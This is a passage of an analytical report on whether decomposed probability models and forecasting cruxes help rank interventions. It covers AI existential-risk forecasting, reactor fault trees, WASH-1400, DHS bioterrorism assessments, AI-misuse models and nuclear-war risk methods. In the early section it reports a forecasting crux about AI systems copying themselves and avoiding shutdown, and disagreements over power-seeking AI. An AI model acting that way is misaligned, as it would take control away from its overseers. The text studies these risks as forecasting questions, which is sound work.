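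One of the researchers replied that only four to six experts had judged each question, and that those experts might not expect this event to prompt a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, worried participants had said that a series of increasingly deadly or destructive accidents would lower their estimates, mostly for Aldred's reason. A crux can therefore affect people differently even when they agree that it matters, and the wording of the event can determine whether it raises or lowers someone's estimate.

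### Eight weeks of argument between worried people and sceptics

In the adversarial collaboration, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants looked for cruxes together. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had recommended. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

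The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

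One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Often-discussed forecasts of AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes.

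People who were paying close attention spent two months looking for evidence that could settle their dispute, and the best they found would resolve only 5% of it. A government that hoped cruxes would bring experts to agreement by 2030 should be disappointed, but this result doesn't necessarily mean the method failed.

But the small reduction doesn't mean that the participants were unwilling to change their minds. At least half of each group had a question whose answer would be 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The groups mostly had different questions, so answering one group's questions would often do little to persuade the other. The worried group wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually seek power.

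The study also found evidence against some simple explanations for the disagreement. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group.

They disagreed much more about what would happen next, mainly how soon AI would become far more capable than people at everything that matters, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Good Judgment's superforecasters likewise accepted the early steps of Carlsmith's argument and doubted the later ones. Both studies relied largely on superforecasters, so the results may reflect a way of thinking common in that group.

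Timing explains part of the gap. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Carlsmith's model could not show this kind of agreement, because its steps have to happen by 2070. Someone who thinks humanity will lose power in 2300 would give step 5 a low probability, just like someone who thinks it never will.

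The researchers traced some of the remaining disagreement to worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and their starting point was the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. If this is right, the method showed that many questions about near-term AI progress were not the real source of the dispute, even though it couldn't resolve the dispute.

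A difference in worldviews is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the groups failed to agree. The researchers inferred the worldviews from how participants argued, and had recruited the two groups for their strong disagreement. The participants may also have missed better cruxes, and the Forecasting Research Institute invited readers to suggest some. Social influence may matter too, because both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute proposes repeating the exercise on another subject that divides people as strongly. If the people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrusted such arguments about the other subject, that would be better evidence for a difference in worldviews than anything participants said about AI.

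## Whether decomposed models show where to intervene

Defenders of decomposed models also hope that splitting a catastrophe into parts will show which part to work on first, even if the overall estimate is wrong. That depends on how the parts are combined and which ones the modeller has misjudged.

### A single chain

In a chain like Carlsmith's, the total is the product of the steps' probabilities, so cutting any step's probability by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth, whether that step started at 95% or 40%. An official therefore can't rank the steps from the chain alone. She also needs to know how far she could reduce each probability and what that would cost.

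Suppose $1 billion of research would lower the chance that safe AI systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones from 40% to 30%, while the same money spent on emergency planning would lower the chance that people fail to contain the damage from 40% to 36%. Because the model multiplies these probabilities to get the total risk, research would cut the total by 25% and planning would cut it by 10%. A funder should therefore pay for research whether the total is 5% or 0.005%. But this choice depends on estimates of what the money would achieve, which the model doesn't provide.

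Measuring reductions in percentage points does not solve the problem. Lowering a step's probability from 40% to 39% removes 2.5% of the total probability, while lowering one from 95% to 94% removes about 1%. This would favor working on the less likely steps if a one-point reduction were equally hard to achieve at every step, but there is no reason to expect that.

A measure can also make a step less likely while barely changing the probability of catastrophe. The invented world is equally likely to be careless, where each of three steps is 80% likely, or careful, where each is 10% likely. Suppose only careful companies adopt a voluntary safety standard, which halves their probability of the first step. The overall probability of that step falls from 45% to 42.5%, a relative fall of about 6%. The probability of catastrophe has a relative fall of only 0.1%, because nearly all the catastrophes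 happen in the careless world.

### Fault trees and importance measures

The official can learn more from a model with several routes to disaster. Engineers often draw such a model as a fault tree. They start with the event they want to avoid and work backwards through its possible causes. If two failures must both occur, the engineers join them with an "and" gate and multiply their probabilities, if they are independent. If either failure would be enough, they use an "or" gate, and for rare events they can simply add the probabilities. They continue until they reach parts whose failure rates they can estimate, such as pumps and valves.

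In an invented reactor, the core can melt in three ways:

- A pipe leaks (a 1% chance each year) and the emergency pump fails (3%).
- The power grid fails (20%) and so do the backup generators (0.3%).
- The steel vessel around the core bursts (0.01%).

The yearly probabilities of the three routes are 3, 6 and 1 in 10,000, so the total is one in 1,000.

Engineers use importance measures to say how much each part contributes. Let P be the total, P₁ the total if a particular part has certainly failed, and P₀ the total if that part never fails. Four measures are common:

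- Birnbaum importance is P₁ − P₀, the difference the part makes between always failing and never failing.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is (P − P₀)/P, the share of the risk that involves the part.
- Risk reduction worth is P/P₀, the factor by which the risk would fall if the part were perfect.
- Risk achievement worth is P₁/P, the factor by which the risk would rise if the part had failed.

| Part or event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
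|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe leak | 0.03 | 30% | 1.4 | 31 |
| Emergency pump | 0.01 | 30% | 1.4 | 11 |
| Grid failure | 0.003 | 60% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Backup generators | 0.2 | 60% | 2.5 | 200 |
| Vessel | 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1,000 |

The measures suit different decisions. An engineer with money for improvements should use the Fussell-Vesely importance or the risk reduction worth, which always give the same order and here put the grid and the generators first. The risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding what to inspect most carefully. A burst vessel would make a meltdown certain, so the vessel merits careful inspection even though perfecting it would remove only a tenth of the risk.

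The leak and the pump tie on the Fussell-Vesely measure because they belong to the same route, which is a short chain. An important part isn't always the best one to improve. Halving the generators' failure rate would prevent 3 meltdowns in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and halving the pump's would prevent 1.5. If the work costs $30 million for the generators and $10 million for the pump, the engineer should start with the pump.

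### Errors in every branch and errors in one

Suppose all three routes are ten times less likely than the engineer thinks. The total falls to one in 10,000, but the generators still account for 60% of it, and the pump is still the better purchase per dollar. She can no longer be sure that either purchase is worth making, because that depends on the total.

Some measures are less robust than this. If leaks, grid failures and burst vessels all become ten times rarer, the risk achievement worth of a leak rises from 31 to about 300, while that of the generators stays near 200. The leak then ranks above the generators, even though every route has become less likely by the same factor.

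An error in one route can reverse any of the rankings. The engineer may have forgotten, for example, that operators might misread their instruments and switch off a working pump, which would happen in one leak out of 20. The chance that the pump fails to cool the core is then about 8% instead of 3%, and the leak route rises from 3 to 8 in 10,000, which makes it more likely than the power route. The total rises only from one in 1,000 to one in 670, but an engineer who trusted the original ranking would have worked on the wrong route.

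The further apart the estimated probabilities of two routes are, the less likely error is to reverse their ranking. Suppose each route's estimate is within a factor of three of the truth nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If one route appears twice as likely as another, there is a 23% chance that it is actually the less likely of the two. If the estimates are within a factor of ten nine times out of ten, that chance rises to 36%. With these larger errors, even a route that appears 20 times as likely has a 6.5% chance of being the less likely one.

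Ranking the branches requires the modeller to be right about how they compare. This is a weaker requirement than being right about the total, but someone still has to show that a model meets it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers unintentionally tested this in the 1970s. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. Earlier attempts to calculate how unlikely had failed. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 proposal at General Electric to combine the probabilities of small faults and mistakes that could lead to a disaster. Within eight months the company realised that it couldn't get realistic results, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports two estimates from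 the 1960s. One put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation, and the other put it between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

In 1972 the commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 60 people worked for three years on the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then taken over as regulator, published it in 1975. Rasmussen's team modelled two American plants, one with a pressurised-water reactor and one with a boiling-water reactor. They combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial failure and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. The event trees for the pressurised-water plant contained about 130,000 conceivable sequences, most of which the team could eliminate as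 physically meaningless or too unlikely to matter.

The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. It estimated that a person living near a plant had a one in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident, and that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people.

These risks to the public were tiny, but the chance of a core melt was much higher than the commission had expected. Wellock reports that officials had long put the chance of a meltdown at one in a million, and that Rasmussen's rough estimate in 1973, made before he had done much work on fault trees, had reassured them. The draft published in 1974 put it at one in 17,000, almost 60 times as high. Much of the difference came from events that had seemed minor.

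| Route to a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor | Estimated probability per year |
|---|---|
| Small leak, from a hole half an inch to two inches wide | 1 in 50,000 |
| Medium leak, from two to six inches | 1 in 170,000 |
| Failure of the valves protecting a low-pressure cooling system | 1 in 250,000 |
| Large break, over six inches | 1 in 330,000 |
| Burst reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million |

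Small leaks contributed about seven times as much as large breaks, because they were ten times as likely and the emergency cooling for them was hardly more reliable. After the first phase of emergency cooling, operators had to realign the equipment by hand to continue cooling, and the team's estimate of how often this second phase would fail depended largely on human error. Human error, together with testing and maintenance, was important in roughly half of the safety systems.

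The valves in the table show how a model can lead to a specific repair. Two valves in a row kept water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of emergency pipes designed for 600. One valve could fail open without anyone knowing, leaving only the other to hold back the water. If that one failed too, the pipes would almost certainly burst outside the containment building, which is meant to keep radioactivity in. This sequence accounted for only about 7% of the core-melt probability, but about half the probability of the second most severe category of release. Testing each valve monthly would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

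An engineer who had drawn the diagram without any numbers could still have seen that a hidden failure left only one barrier, so the case for the tests doesn't depend on the figure of one in 250,000. She would need the numbers to compare the tests with other repairs.

The team offered some evidence that its estimates for individual parts were realistic. For two safety systems with enough operating data, the predicted failure rates were within about a factor of two of the observed rates. A British group using similar methods had predicted the failure rates of about 50 pieces of equipment to within a factor of four. A ranking needs this kind of evidence, although neither comparison covered a whole accident.

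The team also found that a burst vessel would have to be about 100 times as likely as estimated to contribute significantly to the risk. Its low ranking was therefore much less likely to be wrong than, for example, the ranking of the valve failure above a large break, because those two estimates were almost equal.

### The review and the accident

Because critics attacked the study strongly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked an outside committee to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. Data were often inadequate and some of the statistics were wrong. Rasmussen's team had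 also struggled with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts. If one fire can destroy both a pump and its backup, the probability that both fail is much higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

Some of these criticisms cast doubt on the ranking as well as the total. Common-cause failures matter most on routes where safety depends on backups, so underestimating them makes those routes look safer relative to the others. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed.

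But they criticised the commission for making too little use of the ranking. The study had identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important, but the commission's research and regulatory priorities didn't adequately reflect this.

The commission responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Staff could still compare accident routes if the data were good enough, but they couldn't make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

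On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and water escaped as it would through a small leak. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account of the 1975 study, Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Wellock writes that the study had foreseen small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

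The study itself largely supports this, though it did not predict the accident in detail. Its table of the main accident sequences includes relief valves that fail to close, but only in combination with a failure to shut the reactor down, and the reactor at Three Mile Island did shut down. The most important human error in the study's leak routes was failing to realign the cooling system, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island interfered with cooling that was working. An engineer who had followed the study would have paid more attention to small leaks and to operators, but not necessarily to this valve or this mistake.

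One accident gives the study's ranking real but limited support. If small leaks were seven times as likely as large breaks to melt a core, the accident was seven times as likely to begin with a small leak as it would have been if the two probabilities were reversed. The study wasn't the only source of the idea, though. Wellock notes that General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the regulator was overlooking small mishaps that could become serious accidents. The commission had done little with the ranking before the accident, so nobody can know whether acting on it would have prevented the meltdown.

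### Predictions and the later record

The accident is also evidence about the total. The first row of this table extends the study's count of about 200 reactor-years and 50 plants in 1975, and the other two rows use rounded counts of reactor-years. All three rows cover only the two types of water-cooled reactor in the study, so they exclude the Chernobyl reactor.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts expected at the upper bound | Cores that melted |
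|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 |
| United States to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| World to 2026 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 4 |

If the study's main estimate was right, there was about a 2% chance of a core melt by March 1979. At the upper bound the chance was 11%, and at the traditional one in a million it was 0.04%. The accident therefore favoured the main estimate over the traditional one by about 50 to 1, and the upper bound over the main estimate by almost 6 to 1. The accident also counts against Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. At that lower rate, the chance of a core melt by then would have been about 0.2%.

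The longer record is harder to interpret, because regulators and companies changed their plants after 1979 and the study warned against extending its results beyond 100 reactors. The other three melted cores were all at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a single tsunami caused the meltdowns in 2011. If the main estimate applied worldwide, the chance of two or more separate accidents would have been 17%, too high to reject the estimate. The chance of four or more independent meltdowns would have been less than 1%. Most of the apparent conflict with the estimate therefore comes from the common cause of the Fukushima meltdowns, and Lewis and colleagues thought the study had handled common causes inadequately.

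Fukushima also shows that a ranking of risks can correctly identify how a reactor might fail but miss what would cause the failure. The study had identified the failure to remove heat after a shutdown as a major route to a core melt in boiling-water reactors like those at Fukushima. That is what happened when the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami disabled backup equipment. But the study had also concluded that earthquakes, floods and tidal waves were unlikely to affect the overall risk, because designers had to allow for them. An engineer who applied its conclusions to Fukushima would have had good reason to improve the cooling systems and their power supply, but little reason to build a higher sea wall. The study was about American plants, so part of the mistake would have been applying its results to Fukushima.

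A ranking for one plant may not hold even for a similar one. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, which summarises later risk assessments of pressurised-water reactors, reports that the switch to recirculated cooling water accounted for between 1% and 16% of the probability of core damage, with an average of 6%. At some plants, a single human action was involved in as much as 40% of that probability. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory later developed a method for the commission to estimate how much risk each safety repair would remove and what it would cost. Each issue took about two staff-weeks to assess. The method supplies what the importance measures leave out, but it still relies on the estimates for each branch.

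The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) argues that several branches of nuclear plant risk assessments are wrong because they assume that ageing does no damage, that reactor vessels can't fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Embrittlement of the reactor vessel forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. If the argument is right, the assessments underestimate the total risk and also give too low a priority to inspecting old equipment and training staff. Multiplying every probability by ten would raise the total but leave those priorities unchanged.

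### AI and biological weapons

Estimates of AI risk can have a similar structure. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of whether large language models (LLMs) could help someone cause an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The institute also asked how various safeguards would change the risk.

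A hypothetical comparison shows which errors in such figures would matter to a government choosing between safeguards. It takes the median expert's figures at face value, so the new abilities add 1.2 percentage points to a baseline risk of 0.3%. It assumes that a safeguard built into AI models blocks 60% of the added risk and none of the baseline, and that screening everyone who orders synthetic DNA blocks 40% of both.

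| | Risk removed by AI safeguards | Risk removed by DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| The median expert's figures | 0.72 points | 0.60 points |
| Both parts of the risk are ten times too high | 0.072 points | 0.060 points |
| AI adds only 0.3 points | 0.18 points | 0.24 points |

The AI safeguards would still rank first if the estimates overstated the whole risk tenfold, but DNA screening would rank first if they overstated only AI's contribution, by a factor of four. A government choosing between the two therefore has more reason to check the fivefold increase than the 0.3% or the 1.5%.

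Researchers can test part of the increase, though nobody can check it by waiting for epidemics. In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to LLMs affects people's laboratory skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

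The forecasters expected the chance of an outbreak to double if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement in laboratory skills. The trial would test the improvement in skills, but the doubling would still be a judgement, because a terrorist group might already have skilled members or might fail for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. The trial would therefore give better evidence about one part of the AI route, but not enough to rank safeguards on AI models against DNA screening.

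### Quantitative models of AI misuse

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has helped develop more detailed models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits a risk into scenarios and each scenario into factors, including how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each stage and how much damage a success causes. Modellers estimate these factors for attackers with little or no help from AI. They then ask experts how the factors would change if AI systems reached particular scores on benchmarks, and run a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the answers into a range for the overall risk.

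*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. It distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers: a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks, and access to more valuable or better defended targets. The model multiplies these factors, so within one scenario it is again a chain. But AI may change some factors much more than others, and we can use those differences to rank the options.

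Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. With AI, the groups make three times as many attempts and their success rate rises by a fifth, which raises the expected damage to $36 million. Preventing the extra attempts would cut it to $12 million, while preventing the rise in the success rate would cut it only to $30 million. An AI company should therefore concentrate on detecting customers who automate attacks, unless that is much more expensive than stopping its models from giving expert advice.

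The company might need the opposite policy for another kind of attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that AI increased the risk across the types of attack in the cyber models, but for different reasons. In some scenarios it gave attackers new capabilities, and in others it let them work faster or let less skilled people take part. A total across the scenarios would hide these differences.

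There is much less evidence for the ranking than there was for reactors. The cyber models rely mainly on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and both human experts and LLMs simulating experts estimated what the scores mean for real attacks. A model's score on hacking problems is fairly direct evidence of whether it can help an attacker break into a system, but weaker evidence of how many more attacks criminals would launch. In the invented case, if AI increased attempts by only 10% instead of tripling them, AI's effect on the success rate would become the larger problem.

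Attacks also affect one another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that one attack can spread through connected systems, and that scarce data and rapid change make cyber risks hard to model. To include such connections, researchers have proposed Bayesian networks, which can represent how one event changes the probability of others. A network could show that one compromised supplier exposes a hundred companies, much as one tsunami disabled three reactors. But its makers would have to estimate how strongly the companies' risks are connected, and an error in that estimate could make protecting the supplier look like the best investment or a waste of money.

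## How governments and companies use untested probabilities

In April 2004 the White House ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, to guide spending on defences against them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first on 31 January 2006, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. DHS borrowed its method from engineers who study nuclear reactors. Unlike pumps and valves, which fail by accident, terrorists choose what to attack and can change their plans when they see a new defence. Partly for this reason, reviewers later told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment.

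### A ranking of biological weapons

The assessment covered 28 biological agents. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes them as 27 natural pathogens and one engineered strain of anthrax. Battelle, a research contractor, built an event tree with 17 stages, including the choice of target and agent, production, transport and possible intervention by the authorities. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome at each stage, and separate models estimated how many people would die.

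In theory, the tree contained up to 350 million paths for each agent, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. In practice, the number of scenarios ranged from 1,184 for one agent to 192,928 for another. If terrorists used a given agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of about one in 10 billion and kill tens of thousands of people. A scenario with that probability and 10,000 deaths adds a millionth of a death to the expected total, so the result for each agent was the sum of many tiny contributions.

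DHS used these sums to rank the agents. It divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all 28, so readers saw only shares of the risk. Suppose three agents have expected deaths of 60, 30 and 10 a year, giving shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a new alarm cut deaths from every agent to a third, the shares would stay the same, and readers couldn't tell from them that the alarm had saved 67 lives a year.

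DHS had asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the assessment. In 2008 the council's committee concluded that DHS should stop reporting shares alone. The committee thought that nobody could predict the absolute risks precisely, but that officials needed some idea of their size. DHS (2008) replied that senior officials, including the assessment's main customer at the White House, had asked for relative risks, and that it could easily convert the shares back to absolute risks.

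Shares are enough for dividing a fixed vaccine budget among the agents, but not for deciding how large it should be. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised DHS's assessments for not indicating how worried people should be about bioterrorism compared with other terrorism or natural disease.

### Attackers who respond to defences

The committee's most important objection was that experts had assigned fixed probabilities to the terrorists' choices. It argued that analysts should instead derive these probabilities by working out what the terrorists would do, given what they want and what they can see of the country's defences.

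In a hypothetical case, terrorists can use agent A, which would kill 10,000 people, or agent B, which would kill 4,000. Experts think there is an 80% chance that the terrorists would choose A. The government can afford either a vaccine that cuts deaths from A to 1,000 or faster hospital treatment that cuts deaths from each agent by 70%.

| Assumption about the attackers | Expected deaths with no new defence | With the vaccine | With faster treatment |
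|---|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of choosing A, whatever the government does | 8,800 | 1,600 | 2,640 |
| They always choose the deadlier agent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The vaccine looks better if the probabilities are fixed, but faster treatment is better if the attackers see the vaccine and switch to B. Ignoring the attackers' response can therefore reverse the ranking of the options, as an error in one route could in the invented reactor example.

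DHS objected that the committee's approach assumed terrorists knew too much, since even the US government couldn't always predict how many people a biological attack would kill, and terrorists were unlikely to have better models. The attackers' choice depends on how many deaths they expect, which is even harder to find out than what they are doing. In the invented case, attackers who wrongly believed that B would kill only 500 people would keep using A after the vaccine arrived. The vaccine would then limit deaths to 1,000, far fewer than with faster treatment.

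DHS also said that intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. One committee member had agreed at a meeting that analysts could do this. This is a fair reply to the claim that the assessment ignored the attackers' intelligence altogether, but an analyst who accounts for current defences has still not estimated how attackers would respond to new ones. The committee noted that none of the probabilities in the model would change if scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less effective than they had thought.

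As a compromise between the two approaches, DHS could ask experts for a separate probability under each defence the government is considering. In the invented case, if faster treatment would leave the attackers' preferences unchanged, the vaccine is the better choice unless the chance that it makes them use B is above about 55%. The experts would only have to judge whether the chance is above that figure. Nobody could check their answer against past attacks, but they would be answering the question that the decision depends on.

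Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make a broader criticism. Before the attacks, they argue, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using planes. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant. This argument is weaker, because a particular plot can be very unlikely even if the chance of some major attack is high, and an event tree is supposed to add up all the plots. The estimate would have misled officials if they had looked at that plot alone, or if the experts had left it out.

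DHS asked two risk analysts to poll specialists about whether it is suitable to assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions. The analysts reported that the practice was reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst. DHS had commissioned the poll to answer the committee, so the poll is better evidence that specialists disagreed than that most of them supported DHS.

### Errors in the model and in the review

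The committee also found mistakes in the mathematics. One part of the model estimated how many attacks terrorists would carry out before someone stopped them. Suppose the first attack succeeds and each later attempt has a probability s of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s).

The committee compared this with the formula in DHS's report and with a replacement that Battelle offered later.

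| Formula | Expected attacks if s is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| DHS's report: 1 + s/(1 + s)² | 1.25 |
| Battelle's replacement: 1 + s/(1 − s)² | 91 |
| Correct: 1/(1 − s) | 10 |

The model multiplied deaths by this number, so either error could change the result about tenfold or more. The committee chose 0.9 only as an illustration, and the errors are much smaller when s is small. The committee also doubted that even the correct formula would be useful, because after one attack the government would change its defences, which would make every probability in the model out of date.

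DHS said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, that it had not affected the results, and that the agency had since corrected it. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the results were classified. The committee also said that dividing by an unpublished total had made it impossible for anyone to reproduce them.

DHS accused the committee of making mistakes too. The committee had criticised a model of how diseases spread as too complex for the available data. According to DHS, the committee had reviewed a model proposed for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006, and had relied heavily on an epidemiologist who had heard only part of one presentation. The 2006 assessment used that type of model for just six of the 28 agents. If DHS is right, this criticism has little bearing on the original ranking, although it may still be a good warning about the later one.

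The committee also recommended that DHS ask experts for single probabilities, which would be quicker to collect and easier to explain than ranges. DHS had collected a range for each probability and run 500 simulations to combine them. The committee showed that this was unnecessary for calculating expected deaths, because only the average of each range affects the result.

DHS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the department had eventually acted on all 13 of the committee's recommendations except this one. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) did not check whether the changes solved the problems. DHS had added models of how attackers choose targets and transport, and had begun to record whether an expert's answer came from official reporting or personal opinion. Keeping the ranges was defensible, because DHS was also using the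 assessment to choose research projects. A 20% estimate based on good evidence and a 20% estimate that could easily be 10% or 30% count equally towards expected deaths, but research is more likely to change the second.

The committee ultimately concluded that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed the problems. DHS was surprised, because the committee's interim report had called the method adequate but incomplete. DHS also pointed to its own simpler analysis from the same time, which agreed with 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement shows that the ranking didn't depend entirely on one complicated program. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, since two methods can rest on the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists.

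### What DHS did with its assessments

DHS kept producing the assessments, and auditors later tried to find out who used them. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reports that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments of these four kinds of threat. GAO compared the assessments with 12 plans for responding to an attack.

| How DHS used the assessments | Response plans |
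|---|---|
| Directly | 2 |
| As background, according to officials, but without records that GAO could check | 7 |
| Not at all | 3 |

For two of the three plans in the last row, officials told GAO they hadn't known the assessments existed. GAO found the plans generally consistent with the assessments, but planners might have reached similar conclusions from common knowledge about anthrax or smallpox, without reading the rankings or scenarios.

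GAO also examined seven programmes for detecting or responding to attacks. Only BioWatch, a network that monitors the air for biological agents, drew directly on the assessments. DHS used its ranking of agents to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the most dangerous ones. This was a sensible check, but it came after the government had built the network, and it did not assess whether BioWatch was worth its cost.

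GAO recommended written instructions on when officials should consult the assessments. DHS agreed but then put the work on indefinite hold, and in 2016 GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. By then DHS had identified 102 programmes that might reduce the risk of such attacks, and had the more ambitious aim of estimating how much risk each could remove. These estimates would be more useful for setting budgets than a ranking of agents, but they would also depend on how attackers respond to each programme.

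The best-documented use was in choosing research. DHS's biodefence laboratory in Maryland based its research plans mainly on gaps in the assessment. It gave priority to poorly understood factors that had a large effect on estimated deaths, such as how quickly an agent decays in food. According to GAO, the results had updated the data on eight agents since 2010. Oreskes and colleagues had recommended using models to guide further study. But the laboratory can measure a toxin's decay much more easily than a terrorist's intentions, so the research may improve the parts of the model that were already the most reliable.

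### Nuclear war

Congress raised similar questions about nuclear war in a defence law for 2020, which required the Department of Defense to commission a study of methods for assessing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), does not estimate either risk because its committee was asked only to examine the methods.

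It listed seven ways a nuclear war might start. A country could attack to prevent a future threat or to forestall an imminent attack. A conventional war could escalate, or a third party could draw two nuclear powers into conflict. Weapons could be launched by accident, without authorisation or because of false information. These categories overlap. If a faulty sensor leads a president to believe that missiles are coming, the resulting war fits both the accident and false information categories, and an analyst who added the probabilities of the two would count it twice. The list may also be incomplete, which would make the total too low.

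The committee doubted that an overall estimate would help policymakers, because there is little direct evidence, the outcome depends on what leaders intend and believe, and decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept. It was more positive about estimates for smaller questions, such as how likely a border detector is to register a certain level of radiation, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit most often. It also recommended comparing risks, such as sabotage of a nuclear plant and the use of a device that exposes people to radiation.

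The answers in these examples are not equally testable. Engineers can drive a radioactive source past a detector a thousand times and count the alarms, but they can't run a similar test with saboteurs. Narrowing a question therefore helps most when the new question has a measurable answer. Comparing sabotage with a radiation device requires judging terrorists' intentions, so the comparison has the same weakness as DHS's ranking of biological agents.

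Testing one part of an estimate may also leave most of the uncertainty. A second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), explains how analysts can update a probability after a warning, provided they allow for false alarms and missed signals. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one. After an alarm, an analyst who initially put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 should raise it to 9%, while an analyst who started at one in 10,000 should raise it only to 1%. Both can know the system's error rates exactly and still disagree by a factor of nine, because they started from different, untested estimates.

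### Six threats compared

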